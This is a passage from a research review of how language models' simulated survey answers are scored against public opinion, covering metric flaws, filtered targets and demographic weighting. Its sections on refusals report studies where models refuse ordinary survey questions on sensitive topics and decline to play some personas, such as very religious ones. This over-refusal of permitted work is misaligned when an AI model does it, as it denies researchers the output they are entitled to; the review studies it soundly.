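The studies above rescale the probabilities of the listed answers, but Jo did not. In addition to OpinionQA, Jo used 8,714 questions from *Family Feud*, a game show whose contestants guess what 100 people said when asked, for example, to name something people read besides books. The answers are free text, so Jo calculated the probability that Llama 3.2 1B would write each human answer and ignored everything else the model could write.

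Before training, the model gave almost no probability to any listed answer. Total variation should then have been close to 1, because the model's distribution and the public's had almost nothing in common, but the scores reached only 0.5. The formula adds up the gaps between the two distributions and halves the sum. If the model's probability Q(y) is zero for every listed answer, the gaps equal the human shares, which add up to 1, so the score is 0.5. The other half should come from answers that the model gives and the public doesn't, which the calculation ignores.

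The correction follows from the option mass. If the listed answers hold a total probability m, the calculation leaves out a gap of 1 − m, so

true total variation = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)| over the listed answers + ½ (1 − m).

A researcher can get the same result by adding up only the shortfalls, the amounts by which the model's probability for each answer falls below the public's. Nobody in the survey gave an unlisted answer, so the listed answers include every shortfall.

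The table compares three ways of calculating total variation for invented models on the running example, where the public's shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

| Model's probabilities for the four answers (percent) | Listed answers, not rescaled | Listed answers, rescaled | All output counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 for each | 0.50 | anything from 0 to 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 20, 15, 10, 5, and 50 for a refusal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
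| 40, 30, 20, 0, and 10 for a refusal | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without rescaling, a model that never gives a listed answer scores 0.50, better than the 0.60 for a model that always gives the most popular answer (lower is better). The model in the third row, which refuses instead of giving the excluded answer, scores 0.05, while a model that always picks an allowed answer can score no lower than 0.10. A developer who used this calculation would therefore have a reason to make the model refuse, even if refusing were no better for users.

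The average in Jo's experiment fell from 0.50 to 0.45 after training, but the error in the calculation makes the improvement look smaller than it was. The gaps on the listed answers must add up to at least 1 − m, where m is the option mass, so an average of 0.45 requires an average option mass of at least 0.10. The true total variation is then at most 0.90, down from nearly 1 before training. If the option mass had risen to 0.30, the true figure would be 0.80.

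Jo recognised that the listed probabilities do not form a proper distribution and warned that total variation is not the best measure for them. Jo also plotted the sum of the probabilities next to the scores, which lets readers see both the problem and its cause.

A second experiment avoids the limit of 0.5. Jo drew 100 answers from the model for each question, grouped those with similar meanings and rescaled the groups' probabilities to sum to one. The untrained model then reached a total variation of 1 on about 30 percent of questions, because none of its answers matched a human one. Training cut that share to 20 percent on new questions, where the average score fell from 0.74 to 0.67. The trained model's 0.67 isn't directly comparable with its 0.45 in the first experiment, which ignores any answer that people didn't give, while the second ignores any answer that didn't turn up in 100 draws.

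### Leaving out whole questions

Several of these benchmarks also omit whole questions. Santurkar and colleagues omitted questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. Suh and colleagues removed questions that had more than ten options, had redacted responses or depended on earlier questions in a similar way. Cao and colleagues left out questions about respondents' demographics. Their first block runs from question 1 to question 163 but contains only 150 questions, and the description of the split doesn't explain why the other 13 are missing.

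The researchers give practical reasons, and none suggests an attempt to raise a score. But the name of a benchmark no longer identifies a fixed set of questions. OpinionQA has 1,498 questions in the original paper and 1,506 in Jo's. Suh and colleagues use the name for about 500 contentious questions, chosen because demographic groups disagree on them. Jo reports an average Wasserstein distance of 0.13 after training, and Suh and colleagues report 0.106 for Llama-2-7B. Both results are "on OpinionQA", but you can't tell from them which method works better.

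Baselines make such results easier to interpret. For each test set, Suh and colleagues score an even split over the options and a fresh sample of the same human respondents, with lower scores being better. On the contentious OpinionQA questions, the even split scores 0.178 and the human sample 0.031. On the General Social Survey questions, the figures are 0.208 and 0.033. The trained Llama-2-7B covers about half the distance from the even split to the human sample on both sets, 49 percent on the first and 50 percent on the second. Its raw score is worse on the second set, 0.121 compared with 0.106, almost entirely because of the choice of questions.

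Researchers sometimes have a good reason to shorten a benchmark. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards a country's values without retraining it. They ask the model to answer as each of four personas (three age groups and a national average), and use how much the personas disagree to decide how far to adjust its answer. They built the personas from World Values Survey data and used GlobalOpinionQA as one of several further tests.

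GlobalOpinionQA takes 353 of its 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey, so the personas may contain information about the answers to some of them. Removing those questions would make the test fairer, but an average over the remaining 2,203 would not be comparable with one over the full set. Dao-Sy and colleagues report that their method brings a model's answers closer to the survey than its ordinary output. This kind of comparison would still be valid on the shortened benchmark if both versions of the model answered the same questions.

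Removing questions because their answers are sensitive has a greater effect on the average, since models tend to do worst on sensitive subjects. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the model's total variation is 0.40 on ten questions about prejudice and 0.10 on the rest. Deleting the ten questions lowers the average from 0.13 to 0.10, and the excluded mass on every remaining question is zero. If the developer removed only the prejudiced answers and kept the questions, they could still report the excluded mass for each of the ten.

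### The benchmarks compared

In the table, "not given" means the paper's main description of its scoring method does not include the value. Guo and colleagues did not study surveys, but the table includes their work because they measured option mass directly.

| Benchmark or study | What the score leaves out | Are the rest rescaled? | Is the dropped share reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues | Refusals; tokens other than option letters | Yes, for people and models | Yes, refusal rates and option mass in an appendix |
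| GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues | Replies outside the listed options, which include "don't know" on only some items | Not stated for models | Not given |
| SubPOP, by Suh and colleagues | Apparently refusals, although the training example includes them | Yes, in the released test data | Human refusal rates in the test data; option mass not given |
| World Values Survey data, by Cao and colleagues | "Not applicable" and "refuse to answer"; tokens other than option letters | Yes | Not given, but described as infrequent |
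| *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* | Tokens other than option letters | Yes, after filling in missing letters | Not given |
| *Family Feud*, first experiment by Jo | Model answers that are not on the human list | No | Yes, as a plot of the remaining probability |
| *Family Feud*, second experiment by Jo | Answers that did not appear in 100 draws | Yes | Not given |
| Forecasts of readers' answers, by Guo and colleagues | Tokens other than the five permitted numbers | Yes | Yes, as median option mass |

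## Experiments on models trained to avoid some views

We found no study in which researchers trained a model on a deliberately filtered survey and then scored it against both the full and filtered versions. The closest evidence comes mostly from comparing base models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained models. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, be helpful and avoid harmful replies, so any of these could explain why an answer disappears.

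Total variation, which adds up the model's shortfalls on each answer, helps to distinguish a model that has dropped one view from a model that has collapsed onto the most common one. Neither model ever expresses the prejudice, so they differ only in the shares they give the allowed answers. In the running example (40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, with the fourth answer excluded), a model that follows the filtered target falls short of the full target by 0.10, all of it on the fourth answer. A model that always gives the first answer falls short by 0.60 in total, with 0.10 on the fourth answer and 0.50 on the second and third.

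### Answers that disappear as a side effect

*Emulate or Estimate?* compares three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 economics questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. A developer would probably want to exclude very few views on economics. The models answered in free text, and another model sorted their replies into the survey's four options. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers, both for the sampled replies and for percentages the models stated directly. An even split over the options scores 0.271.

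| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training moved the sampled replies 0.12 to 0.20 further from public opinion. If almost none of the public holds the excluded views on these questions, nearly all of that increase comes from giving the allowed answers in the wrong proportions. The post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another, measured by shared word pairs, even at a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. The models' stated percentages either barely changed or improved, so the models could still report how opinion divides.

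This side effect moves a model further from public opinion than many deliberate filters do. If a post-trained model is 0.15 further from the public than its base model on a question about race, the collapse alone could account for the gap. To tell whether safety training contributed, researchers need to compare this gap with the gap on harmless questions.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar narrowing on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The researchers drew ten replies to each question and grouped those with similar wording. All ten fell into one group on 1 percent of questions for the base version of Qwen3 14B and on 28.5 percent for the post-trained version. But two replies can express the same view in different words, so this measure overstates how many opinions the base model expressed.

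Narrower answers can even improve the fit. *SimBench* compares 13 pairs of base and post-trained models on a scale where predicting an even split scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100. It sorts the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, made no difference at an entropy of about 0.8, and lowered the score above that. The running example has an entropy of 0.92, where base models usually do better. On average, post-training directly raised the score by 6.46 points, probably by improving instruction-following, and lowered it by 1.74 points by making predictions less varied. The loss may be larger for sampled answers, because *SimBench* uses the percentages that post-trained models state but the token probabilities of base models.

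Comparing groups of respondents can also help distinguish collapse from exclusion. Exclusion removes the same answer from every group, whereas collapse removes whichever answer is rare in a group, including a tolerant one if most of the group is prejudiced. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), a study of simulated opinions on abortion and unauthorised immigration, found that models underrepresented minority opinions within subgroups. This fits collapse, though exclusion could contribute where the excluded view is also the minority one.

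### What the lost variety contained

A model's replies also become less varied when it stops giving useless answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base model Llama 2 7B with its assistant version, Llama 2 Chat. The study drew five replies to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between replies to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the assistant. Helpfulness, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 5, rose from 2.21 to 4.78, and replies became about eleven times as long.

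Lake and colleagues then looked for information that the base model gave and the assistant left out. On the open-ended questions, the base model's replies with the most of this information tended to be the least helpful, while its helpful replies mostly made points that the assistant also made. They concluded that the assistant loses variety largely because it drops unhelpful content and combines several answers into one long reply. They did not estimate each change's share of the loss.

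The assistant also presented both sides of the controversial questions much more often than the base model, which mostly answered yes or no. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional to Overton pluralism.

Their figures can't be divided into excluded mass and a wrong mix of allowed answers, because they did not compare either model with a human survey. GPT-4 may also have graded some prejudiced replies as unhelpful, which would make deliberate exclusion look like quality control. The measured distance also depends on how the evaluator treats replies that present both sides. Suppose 60 percent of the public say yes and 40 percent say no, while a model says yes 12 percent of the time, says no 8 percent of the time and presents both sides the rest of the time. The model has excluded neither view, but its total variation from the public is 0.80 if the evaluator counts the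 two-sided replies and zero if the evaluator drops them and renormalises.

### Keeping disagreement among raters

Developers can also lose minority opinions before training starts, when they combine several people's ratings of the same reply. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity and four other qualities. The raters disagreed on 85 percent of the replies. Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling the disagreement.

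| Ratings kept for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The last rule discards about 85 percent of the replies, so a shortage of data may explain its poor result. But the amount of data doesn't explain the whole pattern. Averaging and choosing one rater both leave a single rating per reply, yet averaging reduced toxicity more than 1.5 times as much as choosing one rater did.

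On this measure, including more opinions made the models safer. One possible reason is that a majority vote discards the judgment of a lone rater who found a reply toxic. The rule for combining ratings also mattered more than the choice of raters. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, while models trained on all ratings scored 0.084 lower than those trained on the majority vote. Ali and colleagues also found a trade-off between goals. Training for both low toxicity and emotional awareness reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when training for low toxicity alone.

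These results concern who judges the replies, whereas a survey filter determines which opinions a model may express. Ali and colleagues also switched off randomness when they tested the models, so each model gave only one reply per prompt. That leaves no distribution of replies to compare with the public's, so we can't calculate an excluded mass or a mix of allowed answers. The experiment does suggest that a developer can keep minority ratings in the training data and still get a model that avoids toxic replies.

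### Simulated respondents who understate prejudice

Some researchers test directly for missing prejudice by giving a model a respondent's profile and asking it a survey question. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* reports such a test with 5,441 simulated respondents and ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. The researchers labelled one end of each scale as socially desirable where possible, and measured how far the model leaned towards that end compared with real respondents. The gap runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the model gives more desirable answers than people do.

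The average gap was 0.224 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.117 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.187 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini had a gap of 0.43 on racial diversity. In a further test on the World Values Survey, its gap on asylum for refugees was 0.39 for British respondents and 0.11 for German ones. Llama 3.1 70B, however, supported gay marriage less often than real respondents did, with a gap of −0.17, and GPT-4.1 mini's gap on gender roles was slightly negative.

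A model can have a positive gap and still give the undesirable, prejudiced answer as often as the public does. Suppose 50 percent of the public give the desirable answer, 30 percent a neutral one and 20 percent the undesirable one. A model that answers 70, 10 and 20 percent has a gap of 0.20, even though it differs from the public only in how often it gives the desirable and neutral answers. A model that answers 70, 30 and 0 percent has the same gap but never gives the undesirable answer.

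The study's Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergences do at least limit how much the models can have omitted, since a model's divergence can't be lower than the floor for the share it omits. The average divergence over the ten questions was 0.090 bits for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.142 for Llama 70B and 0.180 for Llama 8B. Because the floor rises faster as the omitted share grows, these averages imply that the answers each model never gave account for an average of at most about 17, 26 and 32 percent of respondents, respectively. The real figures are probably lower, since other errors also add to the divergence.

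It is also unclear how much of the lean comes from safety training. On every question with a desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so a model with left-leaning politics would show the same gap. Some of the questions are about ordinary policy, and a developer has no obvious reason to stop a model from saying, for example, that the government should spend less on health insurance.

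Rewording the questions to ask what "this respondent" would think, in more neutral language, reduced GPT-4.1 mini's gap on racial diversity by 0.16, or just over a third. The gap fell by the same proportion on the 2024 version of the survey. The model therefore hadn't lost the knowledge needed to close that part of the gap. However, the rewording made Llama 70B worse on average, and the researchers couldn't show that GPT-4.1 mini's improvement in divergence across all the questions would extend to other items.

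An estimate of excluded mass may hold for only one wording, because a view that seems to be missing under one wording could reappear under another. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of matched comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones.

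### Refusing to play a respondent

When a model refuses a question, every possible answer is lost, including the tolerant ones. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) separated refusals from wrong answers in 26 models that simulated survey respondents in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The instruction-tuned models refused 12.4 percent of the time on harmless questions and 23.9 percent of the time on 29 sensitive ones, about subjects such as gender equality and homosexuality.

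If an evaluator counts each refusal as an answer that no respondent gave, refusals alone add at least 0.239 to the average total variation on the sensitive questions. About half of that, 0.124, matches the refusal rate on harmless questions and is presumably a side effect. The remaining 0.115 is specific to sensitive questions, but the models withheld permitted answers along with any prejudiced ones, so it isn't excluded mass either.

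Zahraei and colleagues also estimated what models might have answered when they refused, by taking the probabilities of the answer options at the first word of the reply and renormalising them. On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers were closer to the human answers than the ones models gave freely, with an average JS divergence of 0.259 compared with 0.320. They concluded that safety training often blocks accurate knowledge instead of erasing it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because models refused some questions more than others and may have refused those they would have answered well. When Zahraei and colleagues widened the set to 222 questions, the hidden answers were no longer clearly more accurate on average.

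Their results for Olmo 3 32B show how a benchmark can miss this kind of change. Over three stages of post-training, the model's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3 to 18.6 and then to 35.7 percent. The accuracy of the answers it did give, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667. An evaluator who dropped the refusals would have seen almost no difference between the last two stages, although the refusal rate nearly doubled.

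Wrong answers were a separate problem from refusals. Of the 29 sensitive questions, models often refused to answer 11 but were fairly accurate when they did answer. They readily answered another nine, mostly about gender equality, but got them wrong. Any scoring rule that treats refusals as the main problem would miss these errors.

Models may also refuse to play particular people. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) describes a simulated survey about abortion stigma with 627 personas, in which Llama 3.1 8B refused to play between 8.3 and 10.2 percent of the personas in each of three runs. No other model in the study refused any. Llama refused 42.6 percent of very religious personas at least once, compared with 7.8 percent of somewhat religious ones. One reply was that it could not "create content that promotes or condones abortion", so the refusal seems to have been triggered by the subject of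 the survey rather than by a prejudiced answer.

When a model refuses to answer as some personas, it removes whole respondents from the sample instead of particular answers. If it refuses a tenth of the personas, the remaining sample can differ from the complete one by a total variation of at most 0.10 on any question, and only reaches 0.10 if the missing personas would have given none of the answers that the others gave. We can't infer from the refusal rates what the missing personas would have said, so we can't tell how much of any change comes from losing prejudiced answers.

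### The missing experiment

*ThinkSafe* (2026) comes close to training on a filtered target, but it filters the model's own replies instead of a survey, removing those that fail a safety check and training the model on the rest. The paper proves that, among all distributions of replies that pass the check, the filtered one has the lowest KL divergence from the original, as P_A does for a survey. If 95 percent of replies pass, filtering can change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.05. This limit applies only to the target, which a trained model will not match exactly, and only an experiment can measure that error for a filtered survey.

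Researchers could start with one base model and a set of survey questions. Before training, an outside panel would rate how prejudiced each answer is. The researchers would set several thresholds, from no filter to one that removes even mildly prejudiced answers, and train a separate copy of the model for each. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) used a similar graded design for fictional characters, raising the share of villains' dialogue in the training data of Llama 3 8B from 0 to 50 percent in steps of 10. As the share rose, the model played its roles better but its safety scores fell.

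Suh and colleagues' training loss, KL(P‖Q), would work with P_A in place of P, provided the excluded answers stay on the list of options so that the loss penalises them. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) uses the opposite direction, KL(Q‖P). To keep that loss finite, researchers would have to smooth P_A by giving the excluded answers a small nonzero probability.

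Researchers should compare every copy with every target, using questions the copy was not trained on. The table shows why. It gives the total variation in the running example for two models, one that matches its filtered target exactly and one that always gives the first answer.

| Answers removed | Excluded mass | Filtered model, full target | Filtered model, its own target | First answer only, full target | First answer only, filtered target |
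|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Third and fourth | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The collapsed model scores better against the filtered target as the filter gets stricter, although the model itself never changes. A researcher who scored each copy only against its own target could mistake the better scores for successful training.

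The test questions should include prejudices about groups that did not appear in training, to show whether the model has learned a general rule or only which particular answers to avoid. They should also include harmless questions, on which the filtered copies should do as well as the unfiltered one. Even the unfiltered copy will make mistakes on new questions, as Jo's fine-tuned model did, so the filter's effect is the difference in error between the filtered and unfiltered copies.

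For another set of copies, used as a control, the researchers would remove harmless answers that are as popular as the prejudiced ones. If both kinds of filter damage the mix of allowed answers equally, the cause is the removal and not the subject of the removed answers. Finally, the researchers could ask each copy what percentage of the public holds the excluded view, to test whether training removed that knowledge too.

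## How exclusions fall on different demographic groups

A developer can apply the same filter to everyone and still remove far more of one group's answers than another's. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey, 800 from a larger group and 200 from a smaller one, and the developer excludes an answer that 2 percent of the larger group and 30 percent of the smaller group gave. If w_g is a group's share of the population and ε_g is its excluded mass, the overall excluded mass is

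ε = Σ w_g ε_g = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.076.

If a model never gives the excluded answer, its total variation distance from a group is at least the share of that group that chose the answer. This minimum is 0.076 for the public as a whole, 0.02 for the larger group and 0.30 for the smaller group. The corresponding minimums for Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence are 0.039, 0.010 and 0.169 bits.

Real surveys contain gaps at least this wide. In a sample that counted Iraqis and Americans equally, excluding the view that men make better business executives than women would remove 38 percent of all answers, but about 65 percent of the Iraqi answers and 12 percent of the American ones.

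### Filtering before or after pooling

A developer who deletes the respondents behind an excluded answer also changes the make-up of the sample. In the example, 16 people leave the larger group and 60 leave the smaller one. That leaves 784 and 140, so the smaller group's share falls from 20 to about 15 percent. In general, a group's new weight is

w_g′ = w_g (1 − ε_g) / (1 − ε).

The change in group weights alters the targets for other questions, even if the deleted respondents answered those questions like the rest of their group. Suppose 10 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller group say that an employer has discriminated against them. After the deletion, the overall share reporting discrimination falls from 20 to 17.6 percent. In the equal sample of Iraqis and Americans, deleting everyone who agreed about executives would cut the Iraqi share of the sample from 50 to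 28 percent.

The developer can avoid this by deleting the answer within each group, rescaling the group's other answers and then combining the groups at their original weights. The table gives the percentages for a question with two allowed answers.

| Target | First answer | Second answer | Excluded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, full | 78.4 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| Smaller group, full | 14.0 | 56.0 | 30.0 |
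| Everyone, full | 65.5 | 26.9 | 7.6 |
| Larger group, filtered | 80.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Smaller group, filtered | 20.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| Everyone, pooled and then filtered | 70.9 | 29.1 | 0 |
| Everyone, filtered and then pooled | 68.0 | 32.0 | 0 |

Pooling the groups before filtering gives the target P_A used so far, and on this question it has the same effect as deleting respondents. Filtering each group before pooling gives a larger share to the second answer, which is the smaller group's favourite. With two groups, the total variation distance between the two targets is the change in one group's weight times the distance between the groups' filtered answers, here 0.048 × 0.6 = 0.029. The order doesn't matter if both groups lose the same share or if their remaining answers are alike.

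The order of pooling and filtering determines who stands in for the 60 deleted members of the smaller group. If pooling comes first, their weight is spread across everyone who remains, most of whom belong to the larger group. If filtering comes first, their weight goes to the other 140 members of their own group, who may have little in common with them. Filtering first fits better if the aim, following Harsanyi's argument about antisocial preferences, is to exclude a view without reducing anyone's influence on other matters. Pooling first is correct if the aim is to describe the people who gave allowed answers.

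The usual scores barely differ between the two targets. Both have a total variation distance of exactly 0.076 from the full survey, because no allowed answer has a smaller share in either target than in the survey. The second target is only 0.003 bits further away by KL(Q‖P).

A developer can unintentionally switch from one target to the other through its handling of survey weights. If it deletes respondents and then recalculates the weights so that the smaller group again makes up 20 percent, each of that group's remaining members counts 1.43 times, and the result is the filtered-then-pooled target. Keeping the old weights produces the pooled-then-filtered target. Recalculating restores the shares of only the groups used in the weighting, so a survey that weights by age and education might not restore a religious minority's share.

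Deleting respondents for technical reasons can cause similar problems. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) examined three ways of dealing with insincere respondents in a poll of online volunteers. All three slightly increased the poll's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election, probably because these respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, which had offset part of the error.

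Filters can also delete a whole group. *Demographic Pluralism* estimates a country's opinions by simulating combinations of age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. A language model first removes the combinations it labels implausible, and the method rescales the weights of the rest. The paper warns that this step can exclude real minority groups. When it does, the estimate omits all of a group's answers, including those that nobody would call prejudiced.

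### Errors that cancel

Wu and Bodhwani give an example of a model that matches the public exactly overall but misrepresents both groups within it. The groups are equal in size and choose between two options. In the first group, 80 percent prefer option A, and in the second, 20 percent do. The model swaps these percentages. Both the public and the model split evenly overall, so the aggregate total variation distance is zero, but the distance for each group is 0.6.

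The same thing can happen with an excluded answer. The table shows the percentage giving that answer in the survey and in two invented models of the 80–20 population.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2.0 | 30.0 | 7.6 |
| Flattened model | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Caricaturing model | 0 | 38.0 | 7.6 |

The flattened model gives both groups the national average. If it does this for every answer to the question above, its total variation is zero for the public, 0.13 for the larger group and 0.52 for the smaller one. The caricaturing model gives the prejudiced answer only for the smaller group. An evaluator who checked only how often each model gives the excluded answer overall would give both a perfect score.

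Wu and Bodhwani present their example as a mathematical possibility, but survey companies have seen something like it. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* says that in the company's first test, simulated samples came within four percentage points of the public on frequently asked political questions. The error averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. A model that rates texts in place of people may also match the overall ratings without matching any group's, so *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares such models with the distribution of ratings in each group.

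### Averaging over groups

Even when an evaluation scores each group separately, as OpinionQA does for 60 groups, evaluators tend to combine the scores. A population-weighted average gives the expected error for a randomly chosen person, an equal-weight average gives the expected error for a randomly chosen group, and a worst-group score gives only the largest error. Suppose the developer in the example is considering a second filter that removes 12 percent of the larger group's answers and 6 percent of the smaller group's. The table shows the total variation floors.

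| Filter | Larger group | Smaller group | Population-weighted | Equal-weight | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.076 | 0.160 | 0.300 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

The first filter does less damage when measured by the population-weighted average, but more when measured by the other two measures. For total variation, the population-weighted average of the floors equals the overall excluded mass, so it gives the reader no new information.

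An equal-weight average depends on how the evaluator divides people into groups. If the evaluator splits the larger group into four age bands of the same size, each losing 2 percent of its answers, the first filter's average drops from 0.160 to 0.076, even though the filter and the public haven't changed. A worst-group score avoids this problem, but it doesn't reflect how many people belong to that group, and it is the most sensitive of these measures to chance.

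The weights for averaging scores are separate from the weights for combining a model's predictions into a national estimate. *Demographic Pluralism* compared three ways of combining predictions: population weights, equal weights and weights that favour small groups. Equal weights did best overall. With Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, they gave a JS distance of 0.268 from the GlobalOpinionQA answers, compared with 0.275 for population weights. Groups with larger population weights tended to have larger errors, so population weighting gave less accurate predictions more influence. The researchers did not establish why these groups had larger errors, and they don't recommend equal weights as a general rule. Still, a method can make national estimates more accurate by weighting groups out of proportion to their share of the population.

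*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* measures how evenly a model's accuracy is spread across countries. It defines accuracy as 1 minus the JS divergence and computes four indices of inequality, including the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest accuracy. It finds that models simulate people in wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. It reports average accuracy alongside equality because a model that is equally inaccurate for every country would still score well on equality.

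With a filter in place, such an index depends on whether the model is compared with the full survey or the filtered target. If the two groups in the example were countries, a model that followed each one's filtered target exactly would have accuracies of 0.99 and 0.83 against the full survey, a gap of 0.16. Against the filtered targets, the gap would be zero. A developer who saw the gap of 0.16 might collect more data about the second country, which would not help because the entire gap comes from the filter. A gap of zero, however, would not show that the model omits nearly a third of that country's answers.

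To remove the filter's effect, an evaluator has to subtract each group's own floor. Subtracting the overall floor of 0.076 from both groups would leave −0.056 for the larger group and 0.224 for the smaller one, even though the model has made no errors beyond those the filter requires.

### Small groups and rare answers

Survey estimates of group floors are less reliable than the survey's national figures. For a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of a group's excluded mass is √(ε_g(1 − ε_g)/n). The smaller group's 30 percent comes from 60 people out of 200 and has a standard error of 3.2 points, about a tenth of the estimate. The larger group's 2 percent comes from 16 people out of 800 and has a standard error of 0.5 points, which is smaller in absolute terms but is a quarter of the estimate.

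Excluded answers are often rare, so the size of the error relative to the share of people who hold the view matters. If 30 percent of a group hold a view, a survey needs about 230 people from that group to get a standard error of a tenth of that share. If only 2 percent hold it, the survey needs 4,900, which is more than most surveys interview in total.

A small group may contain nobody who gave the excluded answer. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, compared three models with 340 respondents to the 2022 US General Social Survey. About 14 of the respondents, or 4 percent, disagreed that vaccines are safe. The least educated group had 21 members. If 4 percent of Americans with that level of education disagree, a sample of 21 has a 42 percent chance of including nobody who does, and the group's floor would then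 appear to be zero.

Larger samples don't remove errors caused by how people join a survey. Pew Research Center warns that opt-in polls, whose participants volunteer instead of being chosen at random, give wrong figures for young adults and for relatively rare answers. Its examples include belief in conspiracy theories and support for political violence, both of which a developer might well exclude. A few careless respondents can distort the figures for rare answers because they can outnumber the sincere ones. If 5 percent of participants agree with everything, a view that 2 percent of the others hold appears to have 6.9 percent support, while a view that half of the others hold appears to have 52.5 percent.

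Sampling error also raises the scores of small groups. Suppose a question has two answers, every group splits evenly, and a model gives each answer exactly half the time. The model's expected total variation is 0.013 from a sample of 1,000 people and 0.056 from a sample of 50. The worst of ten groups with samples of 50 would score about 0.13 on average. An evaluator who reports only the worst group may therefore be reporting the one whose sample differed most from its population by chance. Scoring a fresh sample of the same people, as Suh and colleagues did for their test sets, shows how much of the error is due to chance.

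This affects the most detailed comparison of simulated subgroups with real ones. *Demographic Pluralism* rebuilt subgroup answers from the individual records of Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. These records covered 724,395 of the 917,876 groups it had simulated. The average JS distance was 0.211 for countries and 0.267 for subgroups. When the method generated a single perspective for each group instead of several, the distances rose to 0.314 and 0.381. Country and subgroup errors had a correlation of 0.80 across the test items, so a good national score is some evidence of good subgroup scores.

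Cancellation would produce the higher subgroup figure, but chance probably contributes too. The method simulated about 32 groups for each question in each country, so a national sample of 1,000, divided evenly, would have only 31 people per group. On a question with four common answers, even a perfect model would have a JS distance of about 0.12 from a group's sample that small, compared with 0.02 from the national sample. The uncovered groups came from 17 countries with no public individual records, so nobody can check the simulations there this way.

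### Which groups models get wrong

The Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) tested "digital twins", simulated respondents that a model plays from the profiles of real people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also found that the twins exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. This near-uniformity resembles the collapse onto common answers described earlier, which can remove a prejudice held by a minority even when no filter is applied.

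Errors also fall unevenly in other studies, but the groups with the largest errors are not always the same. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models did much worse on less common combinations, such as Black Republicans, which makes simulation less promising as a way to study people who are hard to interview. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Overall, their answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, so the flattened model in the example above would have scored better than they did.

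Huang and Lee's vaccine study shows the errors in more detail. They gave each model a respondent's age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification, and asked how that person would rate, on a five-point scale, the statement that vaccines are safe. The table shows the average error in scale points and how the models' answers compare with the survey's.

| | Error for Republicans | Error for Democrats | Neutral answers (percent) | Disagreement (percent) |
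|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | – | – | 26 | 4 |
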